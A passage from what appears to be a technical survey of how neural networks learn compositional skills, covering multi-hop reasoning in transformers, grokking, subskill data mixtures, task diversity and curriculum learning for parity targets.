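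Where the correlation is missing, the training data can supply the intermediate answers. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) assumes that every training example lists all of its many labels. Some labels are simple functions of the input, and the others are simple functions of simpler labels. He proves that residual networks trained layer by layer can then learn hierarchies of any depth in polynomial time, without information about which labels are simple. In practice, examples usually come with only one label.

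## Multi-hop reasoning and function composition in transformers

Training examples for questions that chain several facts usually give only the final answer. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", a model has to find Jennifer's instructor and then that person's teacher, but the example gives only the teacher's name. An *h-hop question* requires $h$ successive lookups, each starting from the previous result. The intermediate results, such as the instructor here, are called *bridge entities*.

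The facts a model combines can be in the prompt or in its weights. If the prompt says that John plays football and that the football game is on Sunday, the model can work out when John plays from the prompt alone, and each lookup resembles what an induction head does. In an example from *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), the prompt says instead that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. The model then also needs the fact that quarterbacks play football, which it must have stored during training. Every layer can read the prompt through attention, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

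### Composing h permutations

Wang, Nichani and colleagues designed a task that alternates the two kinds of lookup. It has $N$ elements and $2h$ permutations, which are one-to-one mappings of the elements onto themselves. The prompt lists $h$ of them, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_h$, which change at random from example to example. The other $h$, written $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_h$, stay the same but never appear in the prompt, so the network has to infer them from the answers. Starting from an element $x$, the right answer is

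$$f(\sigma,x)=\sigma_h(\pi_h(\cdots\sigma_2(\pi_2(\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))))\cdots)).$$

Each hop is a hidden step followed by a step from the prompt. A network that did one hop per layer would need $h$ layers, but $\log_2 h+1$ layers are enough if $h$ is a power of two, because the network can compute all the hops at once, each for every possible starting element. It then joins neighbouring hops into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on.

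Take four hops and five elements, A to E, and start from A. Suppose that the permutations contain these entries:

| Hop | Start | Hidden step | Prompt step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A → C | C → D |
| 2 | D | D → A | A → B |
| 3 | B | B → E | E → C |
| 4 | C | C → B | B → E |

The answer is E. The prompt has one position for each entry of each list, and "1A" below means the position for element A in the first list. Three layers find the answer as follows:

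1. Position 1A attends to 1C, because the hidden step leads from A to C, and copies the entry there, D. In the same way, 2D copies B, 3B copies C and 4C copies E. Every position now holds the result of one hop.
2. Position 1A holds D, so it attends to 2D and copies B, the result of two hops. Meanwhile 3B holds C, so it attends to 4C and copies E, the result of hops three and four.
3. Position 1A holds B, so it attends to 3B and copies E.

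Only the first layer has to store the hidden permutations. Sixteen hops would take five layers. But the construction requires positions to attend forward as well as backward, which most language models can't do.

### Why full-length examples are not enough

Such a network exists, but training may not find it. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved a lower bound for statistical query learners, which see the data only through averages of limited precision. If all the examples have the full length $h$, there is a constant $c>0$ for which the learner needs at least

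$$N^{ch}\ \text{queries, or a tolerance of at most}\ N^{-ch}.$$

A smaller tolerance requires more examples, so either the computation or the number of examples grows exponentially with $h$. Yet, as with parity, about $hN\log N$ examples would contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

A short calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. Compare the true hidden permutations with a set of guesses, and let $m_i$ be the number of elements on which the guess for hop $i$ is right. The random permutations in the prompt reshuffle the elements between hidden steps, so the guesses produce the right answer more often than chance, $1/N$, by

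$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\prod_{i=1}^{h}\frac{m_i-1}{N-1}.$$

A random guess at a permutation gets one element right on average, so its factor is zero on average. A network that knows all but one of the hidden permutations and guesses the remaining one at random therefore does no better than chance on average. Partly correct guesses help, but their effects multiply, like the weights in the product model. If the network gets two of five elements right in every hop, its advantage over chance is 0.2 for one hop, 0.003 for four, and about two in ten billion for sixteen.

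### Learning from shorter chains

Adding shorter chains to the training data removes the exponential dependence on $h$. In the first of two theorems, training proceeds in stages with chains of 1, 2, 4, and so on up to $h$ hops. Each stage takes one large gradient step on the attention weights and one on the readout, the weights that turn the result into a prediction. About $h^4N^6$ prompts per stage are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling $h$ multiplies this number by 16, whereas it squares $N^{ch}$.

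For four hops, the stages use chains of one, two and four hops. In the first stage, attention starts uniform. If one hop leads from A to D, the hidden step selects the position of D in the first list, so the gradient increases the attention from 1A to that position. The other lists also contain a D, but at random positions, so their contributions average out. In the second stage, the first layer already supplies single hops, and a gradient step trains the second layer to join two of them. The third stage joins pairs of hops in the same way.

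In the second theorem, training mixes chains of all lengths from the start and needs about as many prompts as in the first. The layers still form in order, one per gradient step. An untrained layer passes on only an average over all positions, which contains no signal, so with exact gradients the next layer's gradient is zero. In the earlier table's terms, the short chains change the parts from mutually dependent to ordered.

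In experiments that followed the proofs' setup, a five-layer network learned 16 hops in stages, and a four-layer network learned eight hops from a mixture. A more standard transformer, trained with Adam, learned four hops from 100,000 examples of one, two and four hops, but failed when all its examples had four hops.

The proofs simplify training by fixing the value matrices, which determine what each layer copies and where it writes the result. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but they keep results of different lengths separate, and each length has its own readout. If the value matrices started at zero, their average gradient would also be zero, so an ordinary network must learn them in some other way.

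### Two-hop circuits that form after memorization

Other researchers have trained language models from scratch on artificial facts and tested *implicit reasoning*, in which the model answers without writing out intermediate steps. The model can fail because the circuit it needs hasn't formed yet, because it has too few layers, or because it stores a fact in layers that the second lookup can't use. More training helps only when the circuit hasn't formed yet.

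Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a case where learning was slow. They gave an eight-layer transformer 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They made two-hop questions from 95% of the facts and trained the model on some of those questions. The other 5% of the facts appeared in training only as single facts.

After about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on new combinations of the 95% became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking, and it differs from the plateaus in most of the earlier sections because the training loss falls early, while performance on questions the network can't answer from memory plateaus.

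The finished circuit looks up the first fact in the lower layers and stores the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The upper layers use this entity to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already present when grokking began, but it had little effect on the answer. The second lookup formed more slowly. The bridge entity was like the information that a previous-token head writes before an induction head can read it.

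Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute the eventual switch to a difference in how much the two solutions store. In this run, memorizing everything required storing 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers, while the circuit needs at most two copies of each fact. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay did speed up the switch, as did a higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

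This account may not hold for every architecture. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers and reports that, on familiar kinds of questions, they followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. It concludes that grokking and the formation of this circuit can each happen without the other.

### Facts that the second lookup cannot reach

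Even after two million training steps, the network still couldn't combine pairs of facts from the remaining 5%, although it had learned each fact individually. The upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it in the second lookup, and training doesn't reward storing a copy of a fact that never appears in that lookup.

A comparison task supports this explanation. The same kind of network could determine which of two entities had the higher value of some attribute, even when the facts had appeared only individually in its training data. It looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

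Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied each hop separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* Their networks first memorized the training data, then learned to answer new combinations of facts from the training questions. In a third stage, they could also use facts that had appeared in training only on their own, but only in the first hop. When the researchers left certain facts out of the second hop in the training questions, the networks failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts there, even if the same facts had appeared in the first hop.

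A network trained only on two-hop questions, without single facts, also learned to answer new ones, but much later. Single facts help because a transformer processes text from left to right. Its internal state after "Jennifer, instructor" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "teacher", so a single-fact example directly trains the first hop but not the second.

Ye and colleagues also found that they could read the bridge entity out of the network's internal state 92% of the time during memorization, when the network still failed on new questions. A better sign of progress was whether different questions with the same bridge entity produced similar internal states. In larger networks or with three hops, however, the states became similar well before the answers were right.

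A change in the training data can overcome the failure in the second hop without a change in architecture. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) also presented each fact in a format where a filler token moved it to the position of a second hop. An ordinary eight-layer transformer then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question. It still needed two-hop training questions about other facts, and it failed if those other facts did not also appear in the new format. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the unused facts to a circuit that the network has learned on the others. They tested the method only on two-hop questions and artificial data.

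### More hops, more examples and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how the training data needed grows with the number of hops. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on facts about 500 people with 20 kinds of relation, and counted a task as learned when the model answered 80% of new questions correctly.

| Hops | Possible questions | Enough without a curriculum | Enough with a curriculum |
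|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000, plus 32,000 easier ones |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000, plus 132,000 easier ones |

These are the smallest amounts that worked among those tested. The amounts tested for three and four hops differed by factors of two or more, and the researchers tried only one amount for two hops. With half as many people and relations, the amount needed grew about fivefold with the first added hop and fourfold with the next, instead of tenfold each time. Larger versions of GPT-2 needed the same amounts on this smaller dataset.

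Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible combinations of relations, not to the number of facts in a chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the network learned four hops from 20,000 questions. But because the first two relations never vary, the network can also learn where they lead from each person as a single fact, which shortens the chain from four lookups to three. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the two causes.

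Without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three bridge entities appeared together, at around step 17,000. With a curriculum that added longer questions in stages, they appeared one after another. Using the same 232,000 questions and the same number of steps, training with the curriculum gave 100% accuracy on four-hop questions, while training on a random mixture gave 3.7%.

Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with the theorem about mixtures. In the theorem, each length has its own readout, and the networks don't have to copy facts into several layers. Memorization may also have interfered in Yao and colleagues' experiment, since the mixture included the hard questions from the start. Mixing did help on the smaller dataset, though less than the curriculum did.

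To see the effect of depth, Yao and colleagues used the smaller dataset and amounts of data that were enough for 12 layers:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The 12-layer network that fails on four hops has enough layers, because it succeeds when trained on more data. The shallow networks had enough data but too few layers, although longer training might have improved some of their scores. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, also calls the number of layers the primary bottleneck for implicit reasoning.

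Yao and colleagues also proved that some sets of relations require at least

$$\frac{h}{8\,p\,w\,H}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $w$ the width of the network and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound is very weak in practice. For GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 heads, at 16 bits, it requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The measured accuracies are much better evidence that a few more hops need more layers.

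The doubling construction needs fewer layers because its prompt has a separate position for every possible starting element, so the network can start computing later hops before it has the result of the first. In Yao and colleagues' questions, the person comes last. To combine two relations before reaching the person, the network would have to store the pair's result for every possible person in the few positions that the relations occupy. Their trained network instead looked up one person after another, in successively higher layers.

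### Using the same layers repeatedly

A *recurrent-depth transformer* passes its internal state through the same layers several times. This adds depth without more weights, and a fact stored once is available in every pass. Wang, Yue and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their network let it combine facts it had only seen separately, though it learned to do so slowly.

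Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this design in more detail with a block of four layers. With one pass, as in an ordinary transformer, the network never learned to combine two facts that it had seen only singly. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, never succeeded. Sharing weights removed the storage problem, but the recurrent network still learned this skill only after it had memorized the training examples and then succeeded on new combinations of facts it had already seen in other combinations.

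For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used a curriculum that started with single facts and two-hop questions and added the next length only when accuracy on new questions of the current length reached 95%. One network, whose number of passes varied at random between two and eight, took more than 1.3 million steps to master four hops. It then learned each further length up to 19 hops in a few thousand steps. When the researchers continued training a 20-hop network on 21-hop questions alone, its accuracy passed 90% after as few as 50 steps.

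The slow part was therefore learning to chain lookups at all. A recurrent transformer can reuse a lookup it has already learned, while an ordinary one has to build each further lookup in new layers. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned longer chains than a four-layer one, but not as long as those learned by recurrent networks of the same effective depth.

Recurrent networks could also handle more hops than they were trained on if they made more passes at test time. A network trained with eight passes on up to 16 hops reached 24 hops this way. Too many passes made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The results depended on an initialization in which each block at first leaves its input unchanged; with ordinary random weights, the results varied widely from run to run.

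In an earlier version of the experiment, the last few relations often nearly determined the answer, because several entities could lead to the same target. The network had seemed even more successful on this version, with good accuracy on 80-hop questions after training on 40. When the researchers replaced parts of its internal state on a 60-hop question, only the states near the end of the question had much effect. They then made every relation a permutation, so that the answer depended on the whole chain.

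## Adding examples of single subskills to the training mixture

A transformer that fails to learn long chains from only full-length examples can succeed when its training data also contains shorter chains, as in Wang, Nichani and colleagues' theorem on mixtures of chain lengths. The same approach works for other skills whose parts depend on each other. *Subskill data*, or atomic examples, need only one part of the skill, so improving that part lowers their loss regardless of how well the model has learned the others. *Composite* examples need several parts, and a mixture presents both kinds in random order throughout training.

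### A separate gradient for each part

The product model shows how little subskill data can be enough. Take five weights that start at 0.1 and have to multiply to 1. Suppose that a share $q$ of the examples tests each weight by itself, with loss $\tfrac12(1-w_i)^2$, while the remaining examples test the product. Since the weights stay equal, each grows at the speed

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=q\,(1-w)+(1-5q)\,(1-w^5)\,w^4 .$$

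The first term doesn't depend on the other weights. The second does, and at the start its factor $w^4$ is only 0.0001. Solving the equation numerically gives these waits:

| Subskill examples, all five parts together | Time until the product reaches one half |
|---|---|
| None | 333 |
| 0.5% | 108 |
| 5% | 30 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 8 |

Adding a small share of single-subskill examples has a large effect because the composite examples provide almost no gradient at first. Raising that share from 50% to 90% doesn't help, because the composite examples become useful once the weights have grown, and a 90% share leaves fewer of them in the mixture.

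The model makes combining the subskills too easy. The product of its five weights is automatically right when they all equal 1, but a real network also has to learn to combine the subskills, and examples of single subskills don't train that.

### Sixteen hidden bits in four groups

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested subskill data on a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The input contains 64 random bits and four control bits. Each control bit corresponds to its own hidden group of four random bits. If only one control bit is on, the label is the parity of its group. If all four are on, the label is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

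A network trained only on composite examples has to find the right 16 of 64 bits, out of about 490 trillion possible sets, with no partial credit for finding some of them. To learn a single subskill from its own examples, it has to find only four bits, out of 635,376 possible sets. Once it can compute the four small parities, the composite label is just the parity of those four values.

None of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples when trained on composite examples alone. When the training data also included atomic examples, which each involve a single subtask, 27 of 40 networks learned it, typically within 200 million samples. Every batch contained 2,000 composite examples in both conditions. The mixed batches also contained 2,000 examples of each of the four subtasks, so only a fifth of their examples were composite.

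Those 27 networks had two hidden layers. Of 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 succeeded, and they took much longer. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks compute the small parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. But the shallow networks also did better with the mixture than with composite examples alone, so reusing first-layer results can't be the only benefit. Perhaps the atomic examples also help networks find which 16 of the 64 bits matter.

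Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that many specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training data. Parity is an extreme case because of how it combines its parts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) combines small parities with NAND instead, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. If one input is 0, the output is always 1, but if that input is 1, the output is 1 only half the time. Each small parity by itself therefore helps predict the label, and composite examples alone provide a gradient for learning that parity.

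Subskill data can also let a smaller network learn a task. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both et al., 2025) trained tiny transformers to combine permutations of six objects in two blocks of three. Adding tasks that involved only one block let networks five to six times smaller learn the full task.

### Companion tasks that are not parts

Added tasks can help even when they are not steps of the target task. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers on prompts that gave examples of an unknown function and asked for its value at a new input. Each task used a different family of functions. The table gives the average number of training steps before the plateau ended:

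| Task | Alone | With one other task | All six tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 13,800 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 9,900 | 2,400 |
| Parity of two bits | over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three bits | over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 3,200 |

The total batch size stayed the same, so with six tasks each one supplied a sixth of the examples. The network therefore needed about 110 times fewer linear regression examples than when it trained on linear regression alone.

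During the plateau, the networks already recognized which family a function came from, but they predicted the family's average function instead of the particular one. Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn, and that training on several tasks makes it easier to find. In support of this, a network that had just left the plateau on one task usually had a much shorter plateau when it was then trained on another.

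The researchers have not identified the shared structure. They tested the obvious candidate, an induction head, by first training networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves, but this did not significantly shorten the later plateaus. A task based on random automata was an exception to the general pattern. It shortened the plateaus of the other tasks, but its own plateau did not get shorter.

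In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) later worked out the explanation in a model simple enough to analyse, a single attention layer without softmax that learns linear regression. Two tasks use overlapping sets of input directions. The layer's response along direction $i$ is $v\lambda_i^2$, the product of a query weight and a key weight for that direction, both of size $\lambda_i$, and a value weight $v$ shared by all directions.

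Directions that both tasks use receive twice the signal, so they grow first and raise $v$. The larger $v$ then speeds up the remaining directions. If $\kappa$ is the fraction of each task's directions that the other task also uses, the main part of the wait changes by a factor of approximately

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

compared with a single task that covers all the directions equally. The factor is smallest at $\kappa\approx0.17$, where it shortens the wait by 17%. Without any overlap, there is no gain.

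This supports the idea of a shared component, but the effect is far too small to explain Kim and colleagues' measurements, in which adding one task shortened the linear regression plateau by 61% on average. Kwon and colleagues also saw the predicted order in GPT-2. When they mixed ordinary linear regression with a version that used only some of the inputs, the network learned the restricted version first and the full one soon afterwards.

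Both and colleagues found that which tasks are trained together matters more than how many. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Adding easier operations, such as finding the maximum or the median, let networks up to seven times smaller learn addition. Alternating addition and subtraction didn't help, even though it looks much more like addition.

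The easier operations seem to help the network learn addition by leading it to represent numbers in order. This ordering appeared in training before accuracy on addition rose. When the researchers replaced the addition table with a randomly shuffled one, so that the ordering was no longer useful, including the same easier operations made the task harder to learn.

A task can therefore serve as subskill data without being a step of the target skill, as long as it trains something the target skill also uses. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a similar case, in which networks could not learn a task called "crossing" alone but learned it alongside any of the other tasks. It speculates that the other tasks provided a usable representation of coordinates.

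However, shared components may not explain everything. Kim and colleagues found that a simple two-layer network had a shorter plateau when several outputs combined the same hidden features in different ways than when all the outputs were identical. The different outputs provide training signals in more directions. Similarly, the earlier vector version of the product model had no plateau when the target had full rank.

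### When a model has the parts but cannot join them

A model that knows the parts may still be unable to combine them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions about several historical events, such as asking them to sort four events by date. They counted a wrong answer as a failure of composition only if the model had given each necessary fact consistently under different wordings and had answered every sub-question correctly.

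Three models had almost the same factual reliability, between 88% and 90%, but failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-event questions that passed these checks. The comparison rests on at most 25 questions per model, and the models differ in more than their training on composition. The researchers therefore also trained several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. The table shows how often each version failed to combine facts that it knew:

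| Training questions | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| 2 and 4 facts | 4% | 25% | 60% | 74% |
| 2, 4 and 6 facts, longer training | 0% | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts, longer training | 0% | 8% | 21% | 36% |

The column for eight facts includes some questions with eleven, and the columns for four and six include some with seven and nine. Factual reliability changed by at most about three percentage points, so better knowledge of the facts can't explain the improvement. Most of the gain on eight facts came only when the training included questions of that size. These questions mostly require comparing dates rather than following a chain of lookups, so the number of facts is not the same as the number of hops.

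Composite examples alone were not enough either. Supervised training on answers to the same two-fact and four-fact questions lowered the failure rate on four-fact questions only from 70% to 64%, and training on written reasoning for those questions raised it to 77%. Some of the original failures also came more from how the model answered than from a missing skill. The instructions allowed at most four sentences of reasoning, and Qwen3-8B corrected 70% to 75% of its failures when it could reason at length. Yu and colleagues also attribute 28% of the failures they reviewed to formatting or scoring problems.

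In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, so that they could control what the model saw from the start of training. The model could answer about 97% of questions about single facts but almost no two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions raised accuracy on them to at most 8%.

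Karmim and colleagues then added texts that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the best mixture reached 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about people in this group who were not in the fine-tuning data. For people who had never appeared in combined texts, accuracy stayed at about 1%. They conclude that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. This fits the finding that the second lookup needs its own copy of each fact.

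Accuracy also depended on whether the composite texts named the friend in between. Texts that named the friend gave 2% accuracy when used alone, while texts that left out the name gave 54% in ordinary language. The fine-tuning questions and the test also left out the name, so only texts without it trained the lookups in the form the model had to use.

Other kinds of training show a similar gap. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on single operations on data structures does not reliably transfer to sequences of those operations. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), a robot controller succeeded at about 80% of single actions but only about 16% of new combinations. Accumulated errors could explain part of this gap, since eight independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 17% of the time. But *ATOM-Bench*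 reports that weak individual skills don't fully explain it.

### How much of the mixture should be subskill data?

No general formula gives the best share of subskill data. The mixture needs enough subskill data for the components to start growing and enough composite data for the model to learn to combine them, but successful experiments have used very different proportions. Subskill data made up 80% of the parity mixture. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' fastest run on two-hop questions, the ratio of composite questions to individual facts was 18 to 1. The tasks also need not have equal shares. Kim and colleagues still found shorter plateaus when one task supplied half the examples and four others supplied an eighth each.

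For facts stored in a model's weights, both the overall share and the role in which each fact appears matter. Ye and colleagues found that networks learned to use a fact in the second hop sooner when it appeared in that position more often in training.

Too much composite data can make a model learn the single facts less well. Karmim and colleagues tested only one ratio, 30% ordinary biographies to 70% composite texts. In one version of the experiment, accuracy on single facts fell to 40% for the people who appeared only in biographies. The best ratio is therefore unknown, even for this task.

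A large share of easier examples doesn't guarantee success. In the four-hop experiment of Yao and colleagues, the random mixture failed even though 57% of its questions had only two or three hops. If a model has already learned the subskills, further training can concentrate on composite examples. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) examines this approach for reinforcement learning.

Evidence from the pretraining of larger language models is mostly observational. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and combinations, such as doing this and then writing the result in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it reached the threshold before one of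 them, and in three before both. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

We would expect this order if models built composite skills from subskills, but it could also arise if learning the combination did not depend on learning its parts first. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, the combination then appears later than its parts even if the model learned them all at the same time. Removing subskill data from pretraining would have been a more direct test, but Liu and colleagues did not do this. They also compared checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show the order of skills that appear close together.

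## Curricula: when the order of examples matters

A random mixture of easy and hard examples can give every part of a skill its own gradient. A *curriculum* changes the examples during training, usually from easy to hard. This can help when easy examples would be too rare in a mixture to have much effect, but it can also withhold examples that the network needs. Researchers have studied both effects most precisely on parity.

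### Biased bits first, uniform bits second

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiment showed that a parity is easier to learn when the input bits are biased. To see how much easier, write the bits as $\pm1$, let each have the average $\mu$, and let the label $y$ be the product of $k$ hidden bits. As in the calculation of the Fourier gap, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is hidden and of $k+1$ bits otherwise. Therefore

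$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]=\begin{cases}\mu^{k-1} & \text{if bit } i \text{ is hidden,}\\ \mu^{k+1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gap between the two, $\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2)$, distinguishes the hidden bits from the others:

| Average of each bit, $\mu$ | Gap with 5 hidden bits | Gap with 20 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.8 | 0.147 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.079 | 0.037 |
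| 0.98 | 0.037 | 0.027 |

The gap is largest at $\mu=\sqrt{(k-1)/(k+1)}$, where it is about $0.74/k$, so with the right bias it shrinks only in proportion to $1/k$. A few thousand examples with $\mu=0.95$ are enough to find 20 hidden bits among 100, although there are about $5\times10^{20}$ possible sets.

In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) trained a two-layer network on this problem, first on inputs with $\mu=0.95$ and then on uniform inputs. It learned the parity in 16,000 epochs, while a network trained only on uniform inputs was still at chance accuracy after 25,000.

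The second phase is necessary because biased inputs differ greatly from uniform ones. With $\mu=0.95$, an input of 100 bits has on average 2.5 bits equal to $-1$, while a uniform input has 50. During the first phase, the network fitted the biased inputs, but its error on uniform inputs stayed at 50%. The error fell quickly once training switched to uniform inputs, since the network had already found the hidden bits and only had to learn to combine them.

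Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that the curriculum works for any even $k$ if the first layer trains on biased inputs and the second on uniform ones. With a loss chosen to simplify the proof, training takes about $k^4$ steps on batches of $n^2k^3$ examples, or $n^3k^8$ operations in total. With the more common hinge loss, their bound is $n^{19}$. Both bounds omit logarithms and the dependence on final error. Without a curriculum, the statistical query lower bound applies, and the exponent of $n$ grows with $k$.

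### The same examples, ordered or mixed

This curriculum includes biased examples that the ordinary run never receives, so the benefit could come from the examples rather than their order. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removed this difference by training both networks on the same data set, in which a fraction $\rho$ of the examples were biased and the rest were uniform. One network trained on random batches from the whole set. The other trained first on only the biased examples, which a program can pick out by counting the $-1$ bits, and then on the whole set.

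They proved that the order can matter by itself. If $\rho$ is below about $n^{-4}$ and the parity has at least six bits, a two-layer network trained with the curriculum learns it in about $n$ steps. Without the curriculum, any fully connected network of similar size needs at least about $n^2$ steps of noisy gradient descent. But with 100 bits, a $\rho$ this small means at most about one biased example in 100 million.

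By a rough calculation, ordering the examples reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of about $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of examples that are biased. That factor is 100 if 1% of the examples are biased but only 2 if half of them are. A network that trains only on the biased examples needs a fixed number of them to detect the gap, so the size of the whole data set must be proportional to $1/\rho$. In a mixture, the uniform examples dilute the gap by a factor of $\rho$ but still add noise, and averaging out that noise takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\rho^2$.

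Their experiments on a parity of five bits out of 100 roughly agree. Training with the curriculum took the same number of steps for every $\rho$, while training on the mixture took more steps as biased examples became rarer. When half the examples were biased, the curriculum was slower than the mixture.

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues used such an equal mixture for a much larger parity, of 25 bits out of 50, in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (2026). Half of the examples were uniform and half had $\mu=0.96$, close to the best bias for this $k$. After a million steps, the network trained on the mixture did well on uniform inputs, while networks trained on only one kind of example did not. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the overall training distribution is essential but the order of examples isn't. This is convincing when easy examples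 are plentiful, but the theorem about rare biased examples shows that it doesn't always hold.

They also proved that a simple algorithm can learn parities of any size from such a mixture with about $n^2$ examples, even if some labels are wrong. More generally, *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions* (2025) shows that a class of Boolean functions may be learnable from one distribution but not from the distribution used to test the learner. In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that training on a mixture with different proportions from the test can improve test performance, even when the components of the mixture are unrelated.

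Order may also be unnecessary in curricula that gradually remove written reasoning steps. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity by first writing out the intermediate results, then computing more of them internally as training removes them one by one. Their experiments on related tasks suggest that training on a single mixture of long and short reasoning chains may be enough. However, accuracy on inputs unlike the training data fell as the written part became shorter.

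### Shifted inputs beyond parity

The same method works for targets that depend on one hidden direction of a Gaussian input. The target $z^3-3z$ has an information exponent of 3, so online SGD needs about $d^2$ examples to find the direction. If the average of the inputs moves by $s$ along that direction, the target becomes, in terms of the centred variable $z$,

$$(z+s)^3-3(z+s)=\mathrm{He}_3(z)+3s\,\mathrm{He}_2(z)+3s^2\,\mathrm{He}_1(z)+s^3 .$$

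The new first-degree term lowers the exponent to 1. Choosing the shift doesn't require knowing the hidden direction, because a random shift almost always has some component along it.

In *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved that this works for a broad class of targets. Their algorithm first trains on shifted inputs until the weights roughly align with the hidden direction, then returns to ordinary inputs. If the form of the target is known, about $d\log^2 d$ examples are enough, whatever the information exponent. The guarantee covers slightly less than half of random starts, because half of them begin on the wrong side of the hidden direction. They also proved that a two-layer network can learn any function of a few bits from about $d^2$ examples with randomly biased inputs.

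### When easy examples teach the wrong thing

A biased start helps less when the target has several terms. Abbe and colleagues tested the target $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5+\tfrac12x_6x_7\cdots x_{11}$, and the curriculum helped the network learn the first product but not the second. It helped more when the second product contained all five variables from the first and one new variable. They suggest that such a curriculum mostly speeds up learning of the lowest-degree term.

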